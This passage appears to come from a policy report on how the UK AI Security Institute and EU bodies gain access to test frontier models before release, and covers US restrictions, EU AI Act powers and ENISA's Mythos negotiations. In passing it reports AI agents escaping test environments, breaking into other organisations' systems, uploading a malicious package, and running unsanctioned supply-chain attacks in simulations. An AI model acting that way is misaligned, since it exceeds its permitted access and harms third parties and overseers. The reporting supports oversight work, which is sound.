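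De Zoete acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to Liam Byrne that became public later that month, and wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had therefore not singled AISI out, but AISI was used to better treatment than other foreign organisations and did not get it for this model. ENISA, which began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, did not have 5.1 either.

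It is unclear whether Anthropic made this decision freely. Its launch announcement limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the US government on adding domestic and international partners. That wording suggests that the US government already had a say in the list, which fits July reports that partner lists for restricted models would need official approval. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's judgement that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the White House's wishes. Anthropic declined to comment.

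### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Prime Minister Burnham met President Trump in New York the same day, during a trip promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety and Britain as an "honest broker" between nations. Burnham told business leaders there that the world needed a single set of principles and standards. Trump called worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme", according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

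Two days later Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. British officials otherwise played down the report and said the two governments were working closely together.

Accounts of the purpose differ slightly. According to Stan, officials wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models; according to Bloomberg, they wanted to make sure the models themselves were secure. The first aim would justify a delay while American companies patched their software, if officials thought a model might leak from a partner. The second is harder to reconcile with delaying AISI's access, because finding weak safeguards is one of AISI's strengths.

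An American review of up to 30 days need not prevent a British one, but it can use up the time available before launch. If AISI starts only when the Americans finish, it may have to choose between running a quick automated test and reporting after launch. It could still test the public version of a widely available model, as any customer can, but it would lose the chance to get faults fixed before launch.

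### Was this the policy for "every new frontier model"?

A senior US official defended the request, telling Politico that "they're American companies" and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's record does not fit a general ban. The institute had access to Mythos Preview in April, before the June order created any new review that could come first. It also tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1 came out without a British test.

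The official's claim is more plausible if the policy was that American testers went first and British testers followed, because AISI could then have received Astra once US officials had finished with it. Checking this would require the dates on which each government received the model. But a new request would hardly have been necessary if both companies already followed this rule, and Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy.

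The kind of release may also have mattered. OpenAI was about to offer Astra to the public, whereas Anthropic was giving a version of Mythos with relaxed safeguards to a short list of American organisations. The US government might reasonably have treated the two differently, but that would be a policy on restricted cyber models, narrower than the one the official described.

For the models launched on 22 September the evidence is thinner. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treated the request as covering them and called it the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Neither company confirmed this to Kelly. AISI did keep working on models it already had. On 28 September, four days after the Politico report, it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier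 OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software that they rely on.)

### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It probably lasted longer, because the request must have come before Politico learned of it, and Mythos 5.1 had been out since 1 September.

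Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed the restored access on 12 October and said AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the change. In a speech that day, Narayan also credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Narayan gave a practical reason for wanting the models, saying two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in official systems.

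Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence that the September restriction had ended. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan named no new model from either company. The minister's statement also did not make clear whether AISI had received Argon before its release. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the Telegraph's report.

Asked how long the outcome would last, Narayan, the minister, said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely, which makes it difficult to say exactly what access Britain regained.

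### What AISI has tested since October

AISI's own posts do not identify any model released since the start of October that it tested before release. In late November, the latest posts on its list were two pieces on biological AI tools, dated 26 October. Other October posts covered Mythos 5's behaviour in the August incident, the security of AISI's tests, and good practice for developers.

This does not mean that developers shut the institute out. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra around the start of September but published its post on the model more than three weeks later, and it does not publish everything it finds. Developers also disclose some of its work in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, as they did for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. Narayan's statement supports the claim that access resumed for the autumn's releases, but AISI's posts cannot show how much of that access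 came before launch.

AISI still gets information from the companies. On 30 November it published a letter to Burnham, based partly on data from OpenAI and Anthropic, about AI systems that help build their successors. By Anthropic's figures, Claude models did most of the work in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The letter also identified a limit on pre-release testing that would remain even if every developer cooperated. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, according to a summary by Inc. Russia. A test tied to the launch date would therefore come after months of internal use, or not happen at all if the model is never released.

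### Can access by goodwill last?

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and wrote that any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". McBride argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

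The October reversal shows that the trend McBride describes can reverse. Washington also has reasons to allow AISI access. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI, and some evaluators in the United States use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. But these reasons applied just as much in September, when the White House asked for the access to stop. Narayan concedes much of McBride's point in the remark about permanence.

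Brundage called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent", mainly because it could harm safety. If only American agencies see the most dangerous models, fewer people look for faults, and the agency with the smaller budget does more of the testing. Other countries are also affected, because AISI briefs allied governments on emerging risks. The Next Web said that withholding one model might be a one-off decision and suggested watching the next launch. News of the White House request came about two weeks later and covered OpenAI as well, which supported Brundage's view that the decision set a precedent, until the reversal.

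The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, and suggested that the country might get software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". The US official, however, gave the companies' nationality as the reason and did not mention speech. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 that same month also counts against Byrne's explanation, because the EU has regulated technology companies more aggressively than Britain has.

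Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers, for which it could set requirements and supply common tools, and to do more research on verifying how AI systems behave. This would give AISI work that the US government cannot interrupt, but it would not replace what the institute did in April. A private tester without access to Mythos Preview could not have told British companies what the model could do.

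Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". On this view, governments should make independent safety testing compulsory.

How much a law would help depends on who is blocking access. If a company is reluctant, Britain could make testing a condition of selling the model in the country, and most developers would probably comply to keep the market. Mythos 5.1 was not on sale in Britain, so such a rule would not have applied to it. If the US government forbids a company to share a model, as it did in the June export directive, the company could not obey both that order and a British testing law, and it might delay its British launch. A law would still strengthen Britain's negotiating position, because ministers could cite a legal duty instead of relying only on good relations.

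The government defends the present system by arguing that trust gets AISI early access to models, which a legal demand might not. Experience before September supports this, since AISI saw important models before or within days of their announcement without any power to demand access. A company forced to cooperate might hand over the minimum, while a willing one can also provide versions without safeguards and engineers who answer questions. But the government has to stay on good terms with the companies it is checking. Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers how they had assessed conflicts of interest before letting Matt Clifford remain chair of ARIA, a government research funder, while he took a senior role at Anthropic.

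### The missing AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Since then the government has repeatedly declined to commit to new powers for AISI. When asked in July 2025 whether it would give the institute statutory powers, the government said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In April 2026, three weeks after the Mythos announcement, Narayan gave much the same answer when asked about compulsory safety assessments for AI with dangerous offensive abilities. The minister described AISI's role as building evidence to inform government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

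Under regulation at the point of use, a financial regulator, for example, checks how a bank uses AI. This works well when the danger lies in a particular use, but badly for a model that can break into networks on its own, because the model is dangerous before any British organisation adopts it and no sector's regulator has the job of examining it. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that the manifesto promise relied on abilities that were hypothetical in 2024 and that Mythos now has. Farrell would combine AISI's expertise with the enforcement powers that the EU has and Britain lacks.

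Pressure in Parliament grew over the summer and autumn. In June a peer asked the government to have AISI draw up red lines for AI systems and to include them in the promised bill. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would ban developing artificial superintelligence and require monitoring of the resources needed to build it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that members of the House of Lords have proposed their own amendments. Sobel's bill goes much further than compulsory testing, and private members' bills seldom become law without government support.

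A parliamentary committee also called for a dedicated AI bill in September. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in December in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. The prime minister wants the G20 to agree a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. Starting with international principles makes some sense, since a British law alone could not make Washington release a model. But a G20 agreement needs American support, and Trump has already rejected worldwide regulation.

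The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged to MPs that the world could not wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In the meantime, AISI plans to publish draft standards, also voluntary, on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research and managing risk.

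## What the EU can demand from developers, and when

The EU already has the kind of law that British campaigners want. Its AI Act obliges developers to assess the risks of their most capable models, wherever the company is based, and lets the European Commission demand documents, access and changes. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The Act and its Code of Practice give the Commission a lot of documentation before a model is launched, but its power to insist on testing the model before then is much less certain.

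### Which developers and models the rules cover

Under the Act, a company is a "provider" if it develops a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop one, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list downloads, cloud services, mobile apps and interfaces for other companies' software among the ways a model can reach the market. A company based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before launch.

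The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure directly, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations qualifies. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

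Developers must count the computing used for the main training run, later fine-tuning and generating private training data, including any samples they discard. They can leave out testing and exploratory research. Their estimate may be wrong by up to 30 per cent, so a company that reports 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and passed the threshold.

Companies allocate computing power before they start a large training run, so they usually know in advance whether a model will pass the threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. The AI Office can therefore learn about a model before training begins, long before an American review would start.

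A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. The company bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission holds that a dangerous model needs the extra rules even if its safeguards are good. The Act exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk, whereas the American framework leaves out open-weight models altogether. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

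### What developers must do before launch

Article 55 of the Act adds four duties for models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises them as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and securing the model against digital and physical attack. The article gives little practical detail, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the duties into specific steps with deadlines.

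Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories keep to it, and may set a lower fine for a company that carried out its commitments. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and access. Samwald and colleagues wrote that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission reserves the legal "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company complies, for formal European standards that should eventually replace the Code. CSET goes too far in describing signatories as having this presumption.

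Signatories must first write a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how the company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable and which safeguards each level of risk requires. The company must finalize it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before launch. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, so the document could arrive as late as about a week before launch. The Framework describes the company's methods, so the AI Office learns little about the new model from it.

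The Model Report describes the model, how the company assessed its systemic risks and what it did to reduce them. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, notes that signatories must submit the report before they place the model on the market. They must also complete a full risk assessment by then, after lighter tests during training. But a report that arrived the day before launch would still be on time, and the company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve it. The AI Office may therefore learn about a problem too late to act on it before launch.

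The Code's rule on outside evaluators comes closest to compulsory pre-release testing. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories must have qualified, independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk. The company must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is close to what AISI asks for. The AI Office can read the results of pre-release tests it didn't run, because the company must send it any available reports from these evaluators along with the Model Report, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

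Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if they have already shown that the model is about as safe as another one, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable search. The second exception could be broad, because the field is young. The Commission has promised to take that into account when it enforces the rules. Companies that haven't signed the Code have even more freedom, since Article 55 requires evaluations but doesn't specify who must run them.

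### Documents, access and withdrawal

The Commission's mildest power is to request information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any further information needed to judge compliance. Each request must include its purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first, which may settle the matter without a formal request.

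Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation in two cases: when the documents don't show whether the company complies, and when the office is investigating a systemic risk to the EU. The office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, says officials may ask for a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. They may also tell the company to switch off logging. AISI has to negotiate for all of this. On paper, the AI Office has the strongest access rights of the four public bodies.

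Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a company to reduce a systemic risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A worrying Model Report is not enough, so the Commission would have to test the model first, or persuade the company to offer a commitment and then make it binding. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and although this step is harsher, it does not require an evaluation and only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

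The European Commission can enforce all of these powers with fines. Its *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, gives misleading information, ignores a requested measure or refuses access for an evaluation. The company has a right to respond first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

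### Can the Commission test a model before launch?

When the enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not specify when evaluations can happen. It gives the AI Office power over "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so whether that power applies before release depends on whether an unreleased model counts as a general-purpose AI model.

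The Act's definition excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a plain reading, a new model that a company is still testing in-house falls outside the definition, and so outside Article 92. The definition of a provider supports this reading, because a company becomes one by placing a model on the market. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before launch, although Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that this exemption doesn't cover tests under real-world conditions.

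The Commission has a reasonable counter-argument. Developers must notify it of a large model before they finish training it, and must assess the risks before launch. These duties would make little sense if the Act did not cover unreleased models at all. The Commission's guidelines date a model's "lifecycle" from the start of the main training run. The Commission also warns companies outside the Code to expect access requests throughout that lifecycle, so it evidently believes that it can test some models before launch.

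But the guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The court could reconcile the provisions by ruling that a developer must assess a model's risks before launch and that the Commission may check the assessment afterwards. That reading fits the definition better than a general power to test unreleased models.

The Commission has a stronger case for testing a new version of a model that is already on the market. It treats everything a company does to a model after the main training run as further development of the same model. If a company releases a model in March and trains it further over the summer, the Commission would consider the summer version to be the model that has been on the market since March, so the AI Office could ask to test that version before its release. A new main training run would produce a new model. Outsiders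 often can't tell whether a company has done a new main run or further trained an existing model, but the Commission can use its information powers to ask.

A model can also count as being on the market before the public knows about it. The Commission counts internal use if it is essential to a product or service that the company provides to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Commercial supply to a few European customers would also count. A model supplied only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was in September, would not count unless it is a version of one already sold in Europe. The Act therefore gives the EU the least power over restricted models, which are the ones that governments worry about most.

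Officials have claimed less in public than Stan's report suggests. The question became practical in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Experts thought the Act did not apply, according to Hardwareluxx, but a Commission official told Euronews that it could if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The Greek news site Newsit relayed a Bloomberg report in which unnamed sources suggested that the incidents might amount to a failure to assess risk, despite the exemption for research. Both arguments concern holding a company responsible after something has gone wrong, and neither gives the Commission a right to examine each new model before launch.

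The July regulation also allows emergency measures, including a temporary ban on making a model available. The Commission can use them if it has initial evidence that the company has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. In principle, the Commission could stop a launch because of an alarming Model Report. A developer might well challenge such a ban in court, since the articles that authorise the regulation cover only the arrangements for evaluations and the procedure for fines.

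So the press claim is too broad. The Commission can require notice of a new model and, from companies that have signed the Code, a Model Report and any outside evaluations before launch. It can probably demand access to an unreleased update of a model already on sale. It has no clear power to test an entirely new model that a company is still developing, and no court has ruled on the question.

Even a clear power to demand access before launch might not help much, because a company could release its model while the AI Office was still consulting the Board, writing its request and appointing experts. The Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" with developers during training, which is a more realistic way to see a model early. The AI Office therefore relies on voluntary cooperation, much as AISI does, although a company that refuses will later have to deal with the AI Office as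 its regulator.

### Enforcement since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The August letters indicated that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

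Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the questions covered what safeguards companies had, how they used outside experts to test models, and how they monitored models after launch. She told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had replied and that the AI Office was studying the answers, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reported in November. She also called outside testing an obligation under the Act, but the explicit requirement is in the voluntary Code.

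By then the AI Office was also looking into the test incidents. In July, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents had reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. These incidents happened during the kind of testing regulators want companies to do, so they are a reason to inspect how companies run their tests as well as the results.

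The Commission found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and wrote to both in October. On 6 November it sent further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Nor had separate reports given it an overall picture. She thinks part of the problem is that the companies don't always know what their agents are doing. If so, larger fines for late reporting would not fix that part of the problem, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

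In December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations might open that month or be delayed until January, according to unnamed sources cited by Newsit. A Commission spokesperson said it had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a breach or a fine for either company. If it does open proceedings, it must give each company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, so a fine is unlikely until well into 2027.

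### The EU's plans for its own testers

The Commission's legal powers are of limited use without people who can test a frontier model. In its July 2026 Action Plan, the Commission acknowledged that most leading outside evaluators are based in other parts of the world. It promised to propose criteria for evaluators under the Code of Practice, which would make it harder for a developer to hire a weak or friendly one.

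The Commission also plans to support an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. It would test models' abilities and the strength of their safeguards, and its work must include cybersecurity. It would support the AI Office and offer developers a European evaluator for the tests that the Code requires, but it would not certify models. The plan describes it as a "European choice", which implies that a developer could still hire a British or American evaluator, so the EU would not be guaranteed a chance to examine every model. But the capacity would make it harder for a company to argue that it couldn't find a suitable evaluator.

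ENISA and the Commission's research centre are separately preparing a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, where participants will find out how well an AI model helps them defend their systems against cyberattacks. Despite the similar name, the platform is not for checking whether a developer complies with the AI Act.

The AI Office is also considering a deeper form of outside testing. On 27 November it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, systems and staff over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* leaves most practical questions open, including whether evaluators should see the company's training data and the models it uses only internally, how long they should stay, what they may publish, and when the company may redact parts of a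 report.

Embedded evaluators could examine models during the months of internal use that AISI's November letter described. They would also avoid the legal dispute over unreleased models, because a company that agreed to host them could show them a model at any stage. But the company would have to consent. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, a few days after the news that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) cites the two decisions as evidence of how much still depends on a company's discretion.

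The news outlet Rapporteur reported that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. These teams would presumably answer to the EU, whereas the AI Office's workshop concerns evaluators from independent organisations. Officials on site could see problems without waiting for a company's report. The July regulation already allows employee-level access for a particular evaluation, but a request must state its purpose and fit the evaluation's aims. A permanent presence would probably need either the companies' agreement or a change in the law. Most of the laboratories are also in the United States, where EU officials have no authority to enter them.

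### Objections and replies

One objection, which has some force, is cost. A developer has to pay for documents, evaluators and security before it earns anything from a model in the EU. Because the threshold is fixed, it also covers more companies as training runs grow, including some well behind the frontier. The Code allows simpler procedures for smaller firms, and developers can reuse earlier assessments that are still valid. The Commission can also raise the threshold, but until it does, a company with a mediocre model that was expensive to train must either comply or prove that it should be exempt.

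Secrecy is a more serious concern for frontier companies. Access rights as broad as those in the July regulation could expose a model's weights to theft. The regulation requires outside experts to follow security protocols and keep what they learn confidential. They must also declare their interests, and the developer can object if it doubts their independence or expertise. These rules reduce the risk but don't remove it. The Commission could reduce it further by testing models on the company's own computers and asking for a copy of the weights only when a test requires one.

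Critics on the other side think the EU trusts companies too much. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing a company used and what its evaluations found. Checking the computing figures would matter for the 10²⁵ threshold, which relies on the developer's own estimate.

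Martino Lena argues that access alone would not be enough, because companies make judgements that look like technical details. In some capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI counted a refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This was cautious, since it risks overstating a dangerous ability rather than missing one. Another company could make its model look safer by counting refusals as failures. Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers make such choices, so that they have to disclose each one in a form that outsiders can compare.

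The largest political risk is American retaliation. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could add to the tension. The Commission can reply that the Act applies to every developer on the EU market, but in practice most of the burden falls on American companies. A better reply is to point to the incidents, because agents that break into other organisations' systems can do harm in any country. Virkkunen noted that several American states are investigating too.

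The EU is renewing its push for a global AI pact, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. It hopes agreement is more likely now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress in November's midterm elections and weakened Trump. Trump could still retaliate, because his administration imposed June's export controls without Congress and could do so again. A developer could also respond to strict enforcement by keeping a model out of the EU, which would deprive European companies of a useful tool. The open letter nevertheless urges the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. If the Commission only sends questions, companies have less reason to take later ones seriously.

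## How the EU negotiated access to restricted cyber models

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and ENISA had no power to demand a model. EU officials therefore had to ask for access. They got it after five months, but by then Anthropic had released a newer version, which the EU did not receive.

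### No EU body on the list

Anthropic gave the preview to about 40 partner organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) names AISI as the only partner outside the United States.

The EU's own security specialists had to judge the model without direct access to it. In April CERT-EU, the team that protects EU institutions from cyberattacks, called Mythos Preview a "generational jump" in writing attack code without human help. In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, CERT-EU also warned that open-weight models were catching up and would gradually give attackers similar abilities. If so, early access would be most useful in the first months, when defenders could prepare while few criminals could carry out such attacks.

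Political pressure grew in May. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, calling for ENISA to get access. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. OpenAI offered the EU its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and the offer probably added to the pressure on Anthropic.

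### The offer and its terms

Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, after Commission officials met the company in San Francisco. The Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June. An ENISA official said the agency did not have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, despite some headlines that the EU now had the model.

The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would use the model safely. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source close to the talks who said the priority was a framework for "secure access" on the European side. Anthropic had good reason to want this, because a thief who got hold of ENISA's login could have used Mythos to find exploitable flaws in sensitive systems. American security agencies said in June that the model had found such flaws in highly sensitive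 US government systems within a few hours (Euronews, 2026).

The EU also had a security concern. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* reported that the talks still had to settle what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos. Info.sk describes this as access that Anthropic would get in return for the model, but it could also be a side effect of using a model that Anthropic hosts. To find flaws in software, the model has to read the code or connect to the system that runs it, so the code and the flaws pass through computers that Anthropic controls. If Anthropic keeps records, it would have a list of unrepaired flaws in European systems.

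ENISA could deal with this in several ways. It could ask Anthropic not to log its work, as AISI does, but it would have to trust the company to comply. It could use the model only on mock systems, which would protect real systems but not reveal their flaws. Or it could run the model on its own computers, but it would then have to hold the weights and guard them against theft. The two sides have not said publicly what they agreed.

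### Washington's part in the delay

The US export directive of 12 June interrupted the talks. Until the Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, Anthropic could not legally give ENISA the model without a US licence, whatever terms the two sides reached.

ENISA nevertheless waited about ten more weeks. Euronews reported prematurely on 7 July that the agency had gained restricted access. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Bloomberg, in Business Standard, 2026) reports that foreign institutions' access to Mythos "remained in limbo" even after the White House eased its restrictions.

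One possible reason for the delay is that the two sides were still arguing about terms. Bloomberg describes months of wrangling, starting before the directive, over the type and scope of ENISA's access. Another possible reason is that Anthropic wanted or needed informal American approval. July's disputed reports that partner lists would need government approval support this explanation. Anthropic declined to comment when ENISA got the model, so the public evidence doesn't show how much of the delay Washington caused.

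### What the Dutch government told parliament

*Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (Aerdts, 2026) is one of the fullest official accounts of how the June shutdown affected Europe. Aerdts, the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs and climate, gave it on 31 August in answer to 23 questions from two members of parliament.

Aerdts confirmed that Dutch and other European users had abruptly lost access because of a domestic American decision that Europe had no say in and no right to appeal. All other users had lost access too. The Dutch government had received no advance notice.

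The government expected the consequences for Dutch businesses to be limited because the controls had ended. Aerdts judged that a ban on one model would barely affect their competitiveness while enough good alternatives remained, but acknowledged that no European model matched Fable or Mythos. Many of the alternatives are therefore American, and a wider US restriction could remove several at once. Members of parliament had asked whether OpenAI's and Google's models carried the same risk. Aerdts named neither company, but replied that similar decisions in future might have a different effect. Aerdts also warned that building any non-European frontier model into Dutch systems increases dependence on foreign suppliers, with risks to continuity, confidentiality and control over data.

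The government was also less eager than the Commission for access to Mythos. Aerdts cited independent research showing that other models can often find software flaws too, and pointed out that much of a system's ability comes from the tools and software around the model. The government advised restraint in using a non-European supplier's model to look for flaws, because doing so creates dependence on that supplier.

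This is a reasonable position on finding individual flaws, but in AISI's April test, Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on a whole company network. A cheaper model that finds the same flaws might be unable to link them into an attack, so a defender who tests only with that model could underestimate the danger. Aerdts accepted that companies without frontier models might eventually become less able to find and repair their own flaws.

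The government left preparations for another shutdown mostly to the organisations that use the models. A Dutch cybersecurity law that took effect on 15 August requires the organisations it covers to have a continuity plan, and Aerdts wrote that the plan must account for the possible loss of a frontier model. The government would not write exit strategies for them. It also declined to discuss its own preparations in public, citing diplomatic sensitivities, but offered to brief parliament in confidence.

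### What ENISA received in September

On 10 September Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had replaced that model with Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, before ENISA's testing began, and the agency would not get the newer version. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts the five months ENISA waited for Mythos with the week or so it waited for Astra. The comparison is too favorable to OpenAI, because Astra was a public release and Mythos was not. ENISA could presumably have used the public version of Astra as a customer, so OpenAI gave the agency something extra only if it supplied a version with fewer safeguards or better terms of use. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did so.

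Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for the Mythos agreement. Legal pressure may also have helped, since the Commission's enforcement powers had taken effect on 2 August and it had said it would seek access to models if necessary. But to demand an evaluation under Article 92, the AI Office would have had to argue that a model confined to selected partners was on the EU market. The Commission has not said whether the threat of using its powers made a difference.

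A day before the announcement, Anthropic had published an assessment of incidents in which four of its models reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. European officials therefore had a concrete reason to examine Mythos 5, and ENISA had a reason to be careful about where it ran the model.

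By early October, ENISA's access had widened to advanced models from Google as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. There is no public sign that it has received Mythos 5.1 or published any test results. In November the agency kept its rating of the EU's cyber threat level at "substantial", but that rating covers the two years to July 2026, before the Mythos 5 tests began. ENISA is still assessing how AI changes the threat, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026).

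### What these tests can show

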